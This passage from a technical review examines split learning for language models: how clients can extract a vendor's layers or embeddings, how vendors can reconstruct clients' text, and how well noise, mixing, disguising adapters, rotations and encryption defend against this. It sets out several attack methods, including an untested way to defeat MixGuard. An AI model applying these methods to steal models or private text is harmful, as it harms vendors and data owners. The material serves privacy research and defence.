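If the sealed tail in a U-shaped split is only an output layer, the client can also recover its embedding table from the gradients. The gradient at the tail's input is an average embedding minus the correct token's embedding. If the client runs the tail twice on the same hidden state with different labels and subtracts one gradient from the other, the average cancels, leaving the difference between the two labels' embeddings. Trying every label gives the whole table, except for an unknown vector added to every row, which doesn't affect the model's probabilities. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, this takes 32,000 runs on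 the client's own machine.

### What the vendor can do

**Limiting queries** is one defense against extraction. *PrivaDE* (2025), a system for evaluating data offered for sale, keeps the number well below 10,000, which is around what successful extraction took in the studies it relies on. A training service can't set such a low limit, since SALT's run on CIFAR-10 needed about 500,000 queries. When the server had fewer than four layers, most of Li and colleagues' gradient attacks succeeded with only 1,000.

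The server could try to protect its model by making gradients coarser. Milli and colleagues averaged each gradient over slightly altered inputs and found that this gave practically no protection. Rounding can also fail. If the server in the one-weight example rounds gradients to one decimal place and the client sends 3 and 103 instead of 3 and 5, the rounding changes the client's estimate of w² by at most 0.001. The server could reject such extreme values. Strong random noise would do more to stop the client, but it would also make honest training slower or less accurate.

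The server could look for suspicious queries, and it might notice the noise sent in two of Li and colleagues' attacks. But a client can also attack using only the gradients from its normal training, and that traffic looks no different from an honest client's.

Li and colleagues made the server's layers harder to copy by penalising large weights in the client's layers during training. But even the weakest penalty lowered the original model's accuracy from 91.9% to 90.4%.

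*Navigating the Designs of Privacy-Preserving Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Shi, Ouyang and Wang, 2025) suggests that both parties could run their layers on one machine, using **confidential computing** to isolate them from each other. The vendor then wouldn't have to send its head to a device the customer controls. But the customer would still receive the same outputs and gradients, and sharing a machine has its own risks. Carlini and colleagues cite an attack in which someone on the same server as a language model worked out the size of every hidden layer.

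**Keeping more layers on the server** was the most effective measure in Li and colleagues' results, but it moves the cut closer to the input. As they gave the server more layers, its model became harder to copy and the client's images became easier to reconstruct. Hu and Li let each client choose its own cut for this reason, and privacy-conscious clients keep more layers themselves.

Splitting a closed language model at a deeper layer would expose more of the model to the customer but give the customer's text only modest protection, because the vendor could still reconstruct much of it.

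In *Split Adaptation for Pre-trained Vision Transformers*, Wang, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a model a vendor can share. The vendor sends the client the first two-thirds of a large image model, with the weights rounded to eight bits, and keeps the rest. A client that added its own output layer to those first layers reached 26.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 82.0% for the full system.

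The rounding, which Wang and colleagues present as protection for the model, made little difference in this test. The original weights gave almost the same result, 26.5%, so the protection came from the missing third. The client was also a weak attacker, because it had only a few images per class and trained only the new output layer.

### Sending a stand-in

The vendor can avoid the exchange altogether by sending the client a weaker version of its model. Xiao, Lin and Han (2023), in *Offsite-Tuning*, describe how this works:

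1. The vendor divides the model into its first and last few layers, which they call the adapter, and the middle layers.
2. It compresses the middle into an "emulator" by dropping layers at regular intervals. It can then train the remaining layers to imitate the original middle.
3. The client receives the adapter and the emulator, and trains the adapter on its own data.
4. The client returns the trained adapter, and the vendor puts it into the full model.

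No activations or gradients cross the network during training, so the vendor can't use them to reconstruct the training text. But the vendor receives the trained adapter, which may have memorised some of the data. The vendor also runs the finished model, so it sees every later query in readable form.

The vendor's protection depends on the stand-in being noticeably worse than the full model. Xiao and colleagues tested this on Meta's OPT-1.3B by reducing its 20 middle layers to eight.

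| Test | Stand-in after training | Full model with the returned adapter | Ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, everyday reasoning | 37.0% | 43.3% | 42.7% |
| OpenBookQA, science | 24.8% | 29.0% | 31.4% |
| WebQuestions, general knowledge | 24.3% | 26.2% | 31.2% |
| SciQ, science | 92.2% | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| RACE, reading comprehension | 38.6% | 38.9% | 37.0% |

On SciQ and RACE, the stand-in was less than one percentage point behind, so a customer with a similar task could keep the stand-in and stop paying the vendor.

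Later methods try to widen the gap. *ScaleOT* (2024) calls the difference in performance the key factor in protecting the model. Yao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GradOT*, turn this into a formula for choosing the compressed weights ŵ in place of the original weights w:

minimise |∇ℓ(ŵ) − ∇ℓ(w)| − λ(ℓ(ŵ) − ℓ(w))

Here ℓ is the loss and ∇ℓ is its gradient. The first term keeps the adapter's gradients close to those from the full model, so that training still works. The second term rewards compression that makes the stand-in worse. The vendor sets the balance between them with λ.

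A wide gap limits what the client can do with the stand-in as supplied. But the stand-in's scores in the table come from training only the adapter, and a client could train the emulator as well. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker could easily build a strong model this way. If the vendor makes the emulator by simply dropping layers, the client also gets exact copies of the layers that remain. In Shi and colleagues' version for OPT-1.3B, the client receives 12 of the 24 layers, compared with four in their split-learning system. They acknowledge that the emulator may put the vendor's model at greater risk, but leave measuring that risk to future work.

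*PISA*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that existing methods protect either the data or the model, but not both. According to its abstract, methods that prioritise data privacy leave the model's parameters on a remote machine. Methods that protect the model need gradients to pass all the way through it, which violates strict data privacy.

PISA trains the server's part of the model to tolerate the distortion that privacy protection causes, uses the client's undistorted data to restore lost information, and adjusts the gradients to improve the client's small local model. Under strict limits on how much the data could leak, PISA performed 23.0% better on GLUE, a standard set of language tests, than a method that put privacy first.

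This is less relevant to a closed model because the proprietary model PISA describes seems to belong to the customer, a data holder who builds it using someone else's computers. The 23.0% improvement is also in task performance and doesn't measure how hard it would be for a client to copy a vendor's layers.

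## Which defences protect the inputs, and at what cost?

No defence tested so far clearly hides a client's text from the vendor of a frozen model without a large loss of accuracy or speed. Noise strong enough to stop the attacks usually ruins the fine-tuning. Mixing and learned disguises did much better in their designers' tests, but a vendor could mount stronger attacks than those tests included. Encryption hides the activations properly but is still too slow for large language models.

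### What ε guarantees

The simplest defence adds random noise n to the activations, so the client sends z + n. Differential privacy turns this into a guarantee. A random procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any message y:

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) = y]

If an attacker initially considers N inputs equally likely, then after reading the message it can assign the correct one a probability of at most e^ε/(e^ε + N − 1). With two candidate documents, this limit is 73% for ε = 1 and 99.995% for ε = 10.

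An ε of 10 barely limits an attacker choosing between two documents. It still prevents an attacker from reconstructing a long, unpredictable text, because such a text has vastly more than two alternatives. But if the guarantee covers only one token at a time, an attacker choosing among 32,000 candidates could become 41% certain of each token.

The noise has to mask the largest possible difference between two activations, so the client first clips them, shrinking any activation longer than C to length C. Two clipped activations differ by at most 2C, and noise with a density proportional to exp(−ε‖n‖/2C) gives the guarantee. This noise has an average length of 2Cd/ε for an activation of d numbers. SALT's activations have 8,192 numbers, so an ε of 1 would require noise averaging 16,384 times the length of the longest permitted activation. Versions of the guarantee that allow a small probability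 of failure need much less noise, but the noise is still far larger than the activation.

Many defences for text therefore use a weaker guarantee called d_χ-privacy:

ln(Pr[M(x) = y] / Pr[M(x′) = y]) ≤ ε · d(x, x′)

Here d(x, x′) is the distance between the inputs, so the noise makes similar words harder to tell apart than dissimilar ones. It might hide which weekday a document mentions but still reveal that it mentions a weekday.

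Values of ε from different papers are hard to compare because researchers scale the noise differently. Jin and colleagues scaled this kind of noise to an average length of 1/ε, whatever the size of the embedding. In the standard method the average length is d/ε, where d is the number of values in the embedding. Llama 3.2 3B has 3,072 values per embedding, so their ε of 0.1 corresponds to about 307 in the definition above.

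### Noise on text

SAP, which Shen, Liu and colleagues presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025, applies d_χ-privacy in split learning. Liu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *PrivTune*, try to make the noise less damaging. Their client runs the first few layers, which stay frozen, and adds noise to the output. The server trains LoRA adapters in the remaining layers. The density of the noise is proportional to:

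exp(−ε‖n − p\*‖ / (S · Δ))

The client chooses the vector p\* to make each token look less like its nearest neighbours and more like tokens a few steps further away. Δ measures how sensitive the head is to changes in its input, and S scores the token's importance from 0 to 1. The table shows results for Llama 3 on film-review sentences, with three layers on the client.

| ε | Attack success | Accuracy |
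|---|---|---|
| no noise | 82.6% | 96.3% |
| 80 | 51.4% | 95.7% |
| 40 | 41.2% | 93.5% |
| 20 | 21.0% | 90.2% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 89.8% |

The formula's p\* and S both depend on the token, so the noise has a different centre and spread for each one, and the proof of the formal guarantee for ordinary d_χ noise no longer applies. S also rises with a token's importance, so important tokens get more noise, although the stated aim is to give them less.

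Compared with ordinary d_χ noise, the special noise mostly improved accuracy. In a test on blog posts with RoBERTa, a smaller language model, attack success was 79.8% and accuracy was 98.3% without protection. Ordinary d_χ noise reduced attack success to 11.8% and accuracy to 88.1%, while the full system reduced them to 8.8% and 92.4%.

Liu, Han and colleagues test PrivTune against attackers who know the client's layers but not how the noise works. They assume the client keeps this confidential, but a vendor that supplies the client's software would probably know it. They also average their results over several attacks, whereas a real attacker would use the most effective one.

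Jin and colleagues tested noise against BiSR, the attack that combines activations and gradients, on a U-shaped split of Llama 3.1 8B. The attack scores, out of 100, measure how many words the reconstruction shares with the original. NoPeek, the third defence in the table, trains the client's layers to make their output less statistically dependent on their input, without adding noise.

| Defence | Accuracy on bank requests | BiSR on bank requests | BiSR on counselling dialogues |
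|---|---|---|---|
| none | 70.9% | 96.7 | 99.0 |
| noise on embeddings | 62.4% | 95.8 | 99.0 |
| noise on activations | 52.5% | 96.8 | 98.9 |
| NoPeek | 0.0% | 97.4 | 61.7 |

The model's accuracy before fine-tuning was 54.3%, so adding noise to the activations cancelled the whole benefit of training without making the bank requests harder to reconstruct. NoPeek made the model useless, and the requests were still readable.

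Text is hard to hide with noise because the attacker only has to choose among a limited number of tokens. As with noise on gradients, only the part along the line between two candidates can cause a mistake. Suppose the client adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to each number, and two candidate tokens have activations 10 apart. The attacker would confuse them only if the noise along that line exceeded 5, which happens about once in 3.5 million tries. Even with 32,000 candidates this far apart, the attacker would choose the wrong token less than 1% of the time.

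This calculation assumes the attacker has an exact copy of the head, as the vendor of a frozen model does. Unlike the attacker, the model has no list of candidates to compare with, so the same noise degrades its predictions more than it degrades the attack.

Jin and colleagues give another reason. The server can run its copy of the tail on the trunk's output and read off the predicted tokens. The client needs those predictions to be good, so noise that blocks this attack also prevents useful training. *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) similarly finds that existing defences mostly protect the head and do little against attacks through the tail.

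A client can also alter the words before they reach the head. Cape, a method in Liu and colleagues' survey, replaces tokens at random, favouring replacements that are close in meaning and fit the context. The client can do this even when the head is sealed, but the adapter then trains on altered text.

### SALT's noise test

Okada and Nishio use noise to protect privacy and train the SALT adapter to recover the lost accuracy. They don't claim that SALT protects privacy by itself. In their test on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the client adds Gaussian noise to the adapter's output, both during training and afterwards. An attacker then tries to reconstruct the images, and they score the results by structural similarity, which is 1 for a perfect copy.

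As the noise level σ rose from 0 to 1, similarity fell from about 0.5 to 0.04. With the adapter, accuracy was still about 88% at σ = 1. Without it, accuracy fell from about 89% to less than 50% at σ = 1.1.

The accuracy result is impressive, but the privacy result is weak evidence of protection. The attacker trained its decoder on clean activations from the original head and then applied it to noisy ones, so the decoder never learned to discount noise. If clean values have typical size s and the noise has typical size σ, the best linear estimate multiplies each noisy value by s²/(s² + σ²), whereas a decoder trained on clean data carries all the noise into the reconstructed image. The attack was also mediocre without noise, reaching only about 0.5.

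The attacker didn't have the adapter either. As explained earlier, a vendor might be able to work out the adapter from the gradients it sends, and could then train a decoder on noisy, adapted activations.

The adapter might undo some of the protection. SALT doesn't limit the size of the adapter's output, and the same noise hides less of a larger output. A classifier often gives the same answer when all its activations are scaled up by the same factor, so training could favour larger ones. That would raise accuracy but also make the images easier to recover. The published test wouldn't detect this, because its decoder was trained only on unadapted activations.

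The client could instead add the noise before the adapter, by clipping the head's output, adding noise once for each training example, and storing the result as the adapter's only input. If the adapter then enlarged the activations, it would enlarge the noise too, and the server couldn't average the noise away over 20 epochs because the noise would never change. A differential privacy guarantee still holds after any further processing of the protected value, so one guarantee for the input would cover the whole training run. It wouldn't cover the labels that SALT sends separately. The adapter might also learn less from fixed noise than from fresh noise, and Okada and Nishio tested only fresh noise.

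### Mixing in other texts

Secret mixup, which Politis and Pappas tested on GPT-2, replaces each activation with a blend:

z̃ = 0.75z + 0.25z_decoy

The decoys are real activations from earlier training data. The client also runs the decoy separately to compute its gradient, then subtracts the decoy's share from the gradient the server returns. This correction would be exact if the server's layers were linear, but they aren't, and perplexity rose by 27% to 32%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss rose by about 0.24 to 0.28.

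The attackers still recovered 83% to 91% of tokens. They rebuilt at most 1.48% of the 32-token passages exactly, but a passage with three to five wrong tokens is usually still understandable. They recovered 48% to 66% of names, compared with 67% to 97% without the defence, but at least 94% of numbers. In a company's contracts or accounts, the numbers may be the most sensitive part.

Politis and Pappas used the same attacks they had run on the unprotected model, so an attacker who took the mixing into account might do better. For example, a server that had already reconstructed earlier training text could recompute the decoys' activations, test which one fitted, and subtract it.

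MixGuard, from Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Mixology*, uses a more elaborate mixture in a U-shaped split:

1. The client inserts secret random tokens into its text.
2. It runs the text and several unrelated texts through the head, and combines the activations into a set of mixed messages.
3. It scrambles the messages with a secret matrix before sending them.
4. The server runs its layers on each message and returns the results.
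5. The client unscrambles the results and combines them so that the unrelated texts cancel. A small calibration network, trained on public text, corrects the remaining error.

For instance, if h is the private activation and u an unrelated one, the mixed messages could be 3h + 2u and 2h + 2u. Subtracting the second from the first leaves h. But the client subtracts the outputs of the server's layers, not the messages themselves. Those layers aren't linear, so the result is approximate and needs the correction.

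On school mathematics problems with Qwen3-1.7B, MixGuard lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 45.5%. A trained decoder's score fell from 76.0 to 4.2 out of 100, and the score of TAG, a gradient attack, fell from 74.3 to 30.3. On a task that turns structured data into sentences, quality fell more, from 43.2 to 39.7. The client also sends several messages instead of one, which multiplies the traffic.

Chen, Gao and colleagues report that MixGuard withstands adaptive attacks as well. However, the vendor of a frozen model could exploit the property that makes the scheme work. The client can recover h by combining the mixed messages, so h is always an exact weighted sum of them, even after scrambling. In symbols, let H be the stacked activations, A the mixing matrix, B the scrambling matrix and v the secret signs the client uses to combine the results. The server receives Q = BAH, and the client chooses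 A so that:

vᵀB⁻¹Q = vᵀAH = h

The vendor doesn't know v, A or B, but it can run the frozen head on each candidate token and check whether the resulting activation is a weighted sum of the messages at that position. There are only a few messages and each has thousands of numbers, so a wrong token would almost never pass. The vendor might also recover the unrelated texts, and would then have to decide which text was private. This mathematical argument is untested, and it assumes the vendor has an exact copy of the client's head, whereas the client in these experiments trained its head.

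Another result suggests that a frozen head might weaken MixGuard. On a grammar test, removing the calibration network raised the decoder's score from 13.5 to 59.4. That network runs on the client after the server replies, so it can affect later activations only by changing how the head is trained, and a closed head doesn't change.

MixGuard also adds noise to the gradients in proportion to the calibration error. The main formula calculates this error from the server's output for the unmixed private text, which the client can't get without sending that text's activations unprotected. The published algorithm avoids this problem by comparing the output before and after calibration.

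### Adapters that disguise and restore

Jin and colleagues propose PrivPair, which trains two small networks on the client. The first disguises the head's output s_A, and the second repairs what the server returns:

s′_A = s_A + h₁(s_A)

ŝ_B = s′_B + h₂(s′_B, s′_A − s_A)

Here s′_B is the trunk's output for the disguised activations. Training pushes the first network to make the server's predictions wrong, and the second to restore the output the trunk would have given without the disguise. The second network has an advantage over the server because it has access to the exact changes the first one made.

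On the bank requests from the noise test, PrivPair lowered BiSR's score from 96.7 to 8.0, but accuracy also fell, from 70.9% to 66.4%. On counselling dialogues, it lowered BiSR's score from 99.0 to 26.6 with almost no loss of quality. Across four models and three datasets, BiSR never scored more than 27.3 against PrivPair. Training took about 40% longer, mostly because the two networks had to be prepared first.

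These are the best results for a defence against a server that knows the head and tail. But the attack's decoder was trained on undisguised activations. Jin and colleagues didn't retrain it, arguing that the server couldn't obtain pairs of known texts and disguised activations because the first network stays on the client.

The preparation phase seems to provide such pairs. The client trains both networks by running public text through the model with and without the disguise. Because the trunk is on the server, the server receives both versions of each text's activations. It can reconstruct the public text from the plain version and match it with the disguised one. At eight texts per step, the 256 preparation steps would give it about 2,000 pairs, with more each time the client refreshes the networks. The early pairs come from an unfinished disguise, but the later ones should be close to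 the final version. A decoder trained on these pairs would be a much stronger test.

PrivPair could fit a closed model, since neither of its networks needs to be inside the vendor's layers. The vendor would have to provide a sealed tail that supports backpropagation, and the client would need an ordinary adapter for the task itself.

### Rotations and permutations

A client can also disguise activations by multiplying them by a secret rotation matrix Q, which gives h′ = hQ. Anyone with Q can recover the activations exactly by computing h = h′Qᵀ, so the model loses no accuracy, but the protection depends on who holds Q.

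If the server has Q, as in the scheme described earlier, the rotation hides nothing from the vendor, and ordinary transport encryption already stops a network observer from reading the data.

If only the client has Q, the server can't run its normal layers on the rotated values. A layer that computes hW would need the altered weights QᵀW. With a closed model, neither side can prepare these alone, because the client doesn't have W and the vendor doesn't have Q. Even if a third party prepared them, the vendor could usually work out Q by comparing QᵀW with W.

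A rotation also preserves the length of every activation and the angles between them, so an attacker with the head can check guesses against these quantities without the key. Knowing some of the text makes the attack easier. On a 27-billion-parameter model with 5,120 numbers per token, Politis and Pappas report that an attacker needed about 258 known tokens to recover half of the others when the cut came after the first layer, and 618 when it came after the eighth. Changing the key more often leaves fewer known tokens under each key, but it slows the system. In a test with a 12-billion-parameter model, changing the key every 16 tokens reduced the speed from 7.6 to 2.8 tokens per second.

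Permutations, which only shuffle the numbers in each activation, are easier to compute with because many operations treat every number alike. But they give little protection from an attacker who knows the head. The attacker can sort the shuffled numbers and compare them with the sorted numbers that each candidate token would produce. Sorting removes the arrangement, so the huge number of possible arrangements that Gupta and Raskar relied on doesn't help. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) broke permutation-based schemes for private use of language models, and Politis and Pappas cite this result as a warning about any disguise the host can undo.

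### Encryption and trusted hardware

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on numbers it can't read. In the small network from the first section, the client would encrypt its activation, 6. The server would multiply the encrypted number by its weight, 0.5, and the client would decrypt the answer, 3. Additions and multiplications work well under this encryption, but attention, normalisation and activation functions also need other operations, which the server has to approximate using a lot of computation.

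Chen, Gao and colleagues list five split learning systems that use homomorphic encryption. The designers evaluated all five systems only on classification, and two of the systems protect inference but not training. Chen, Gao and colleagues conclude that homomorphic encryption is still impractical for split learning with large language models.

Secure computation divides each number into random parts held by different machines, which compute the result together without revealing their parts. It can hide the vendor's weights from the client as well as the client's data from the vendor. Delphi, one such system for neural networks, requires less work because its cryptography and network are designed together, but Okada and Nishio still consider it too slow.

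Both papers describe this overhead in words and give no running times. A customer could accept little slowdown, because the fine-tuning run that Basubeit and colleagues analysed would already take 317 hours with an unprotected U-shaped split. A method only ten times slower would need more than four months.

| Method | What it hides from the server's operator | What the client must trust |
|---|---|---|
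| Homomorphic encryption | activations and gradients, while encrypted | the cryptography |
| Secure computation | the client's numbers, and the weights from the client | that the parties don't pool their parts |
| Trusted hardware | everything inside the protected area | the chip's maker and the software running on it |

Trusted hardware runs the model in an area of a processor that the machine's operator can't read. The data is decrypted only inside that area, and computing on decrypted data avoids the heavy arithmetic of the other two methods. A client that trusts the hardware and has checked the software can send its documents there directly. Splitting the model would then add little privacy, though it could still keep the adapter with the client. The software check is essential because the hardware keeps outsiders from reading the text but wouldn't stop a vendor's dishonest program from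 copying it inside the protected area.

None of these methods hides the size of the messages, and protection ends when a party decrypts them. If the client sends an unencrypted gradient back to the vendor, the attacks on gradients still work.

### How tests can mislead

In November 2026, Politis and Pappas re-examined the evidence from their research programme. In its largest experiment, none of 19 configurations passed a joint test of privacy, model quality and benefit from the server's layers. Thirteen leaked more than the test allowed. The other six failed on quality or benefit, and their privacy remained undetermined.

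Before testing a defence, researchers should check that each attack succeeds on unprotected data and finds nothing in scrambled data. Only four of the 24 required attacks passed this check. The 13 privacy failures still stand, because those four attacks found the leaks. But no configuration could have earned a pass, because the other 20 attacks were unreliable.

A smaller experiment tested seven versions of noise and rounding with better attacks. All seven leaked information about the next character's type at about five times the permitted level, and rounding activations to one or two bits also damaged the model too much. These attacks measured properties such as the share of punctuation and didn't reconstruct text, so these leaks are less serious than those in the BiSR tests.

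The review covers one team's work, and its authors chose the cases after they knew the results. It can't show how common such mistakes are elsewhere, but other studies contain similar problems.

In *The Art of Mixology*, a decoder scored 76.0 on unprotected mathematics problems and BiSR only 42.4. BiSR is meant to improve on a decoder's guess, so a working version should do at least as well. In the original study, it scored 96.0 on school mathematics with Llama 2. BiSR's low scores against MixGuard are therefore weak evidence that MixGuard resists it.

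A tester can also overlook one of the messages, as happened with the decoys whose gradients were zero. Someone who tested only the activations would overestimate the protection from DP-Forward, a defence that adds noise to them. On the mathematics problems, DP-Forward lowered the decoder's score from 76.0 to 57.0, but TAG's only from 74.3 to 74.0.

In another error, the team shifted the labels by one position, so the evaluation scored the attacker's guess from each token's activation against the next token. If the text was "the contract ends", an attacker who correctly recovered "the" and "contract" would be marked against "contract" and "ends", and score zero. The experiment measured how well activations predict the next token, so it gave no evidence that the defence hid the current one.

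The same part of the programme shows that loss can be a misleading measure of quality. The defence raised the loss by only 0.034, within the limit, but the share of answer tokens the model predicted correctly fell from 34.8% to 18.2%. In all six comparisons, a model the client trained alone also did better than the split model, so the client took on the privacy risk of using the server for no benefit.

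Some studies estimate mutual information, which measures how much a message Z reveals about an input X. A common method trains a network T to distinguish real pairs of X and Z from random pairs, and computes:

E[T(X, Z)] − ln E[e^T(X, Z′)] ≤ I(X; Z)

Z′ is a message unrelated to X. Apart from sampling error, the estimate can't exceed the true mutual information, but it can be far below it. Suppose the client sends one of 256 symbols with no protection. The message reveals all 8 bits, yet a network that always outputs zero gives an estimate of zero. A low estimate may therefore mean only that the network learned nothing. Combining two such estimates doesn't help, because both can be too low.

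The unit of scoring also matters, because secret mixup looks excellent if the score counts whole passages and poor if it counts tokens. Token scores can mislead too. When attackers also used gradients, token scores barely changed, even though exact copies rose sharply.

When testing a defence, the hardest problem to rule out is that the attacker hasn't adapted to it. Politis and Pappas cite two independent studies of this problem. In *Learning to Invert*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) broke federated learning defences that had held up against fixed attacks. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) measured between 1.16 and 6.59 times as much leakage from a set of face images when the attack adapted. The measured leakage also depended on which image features the evaluation compared.
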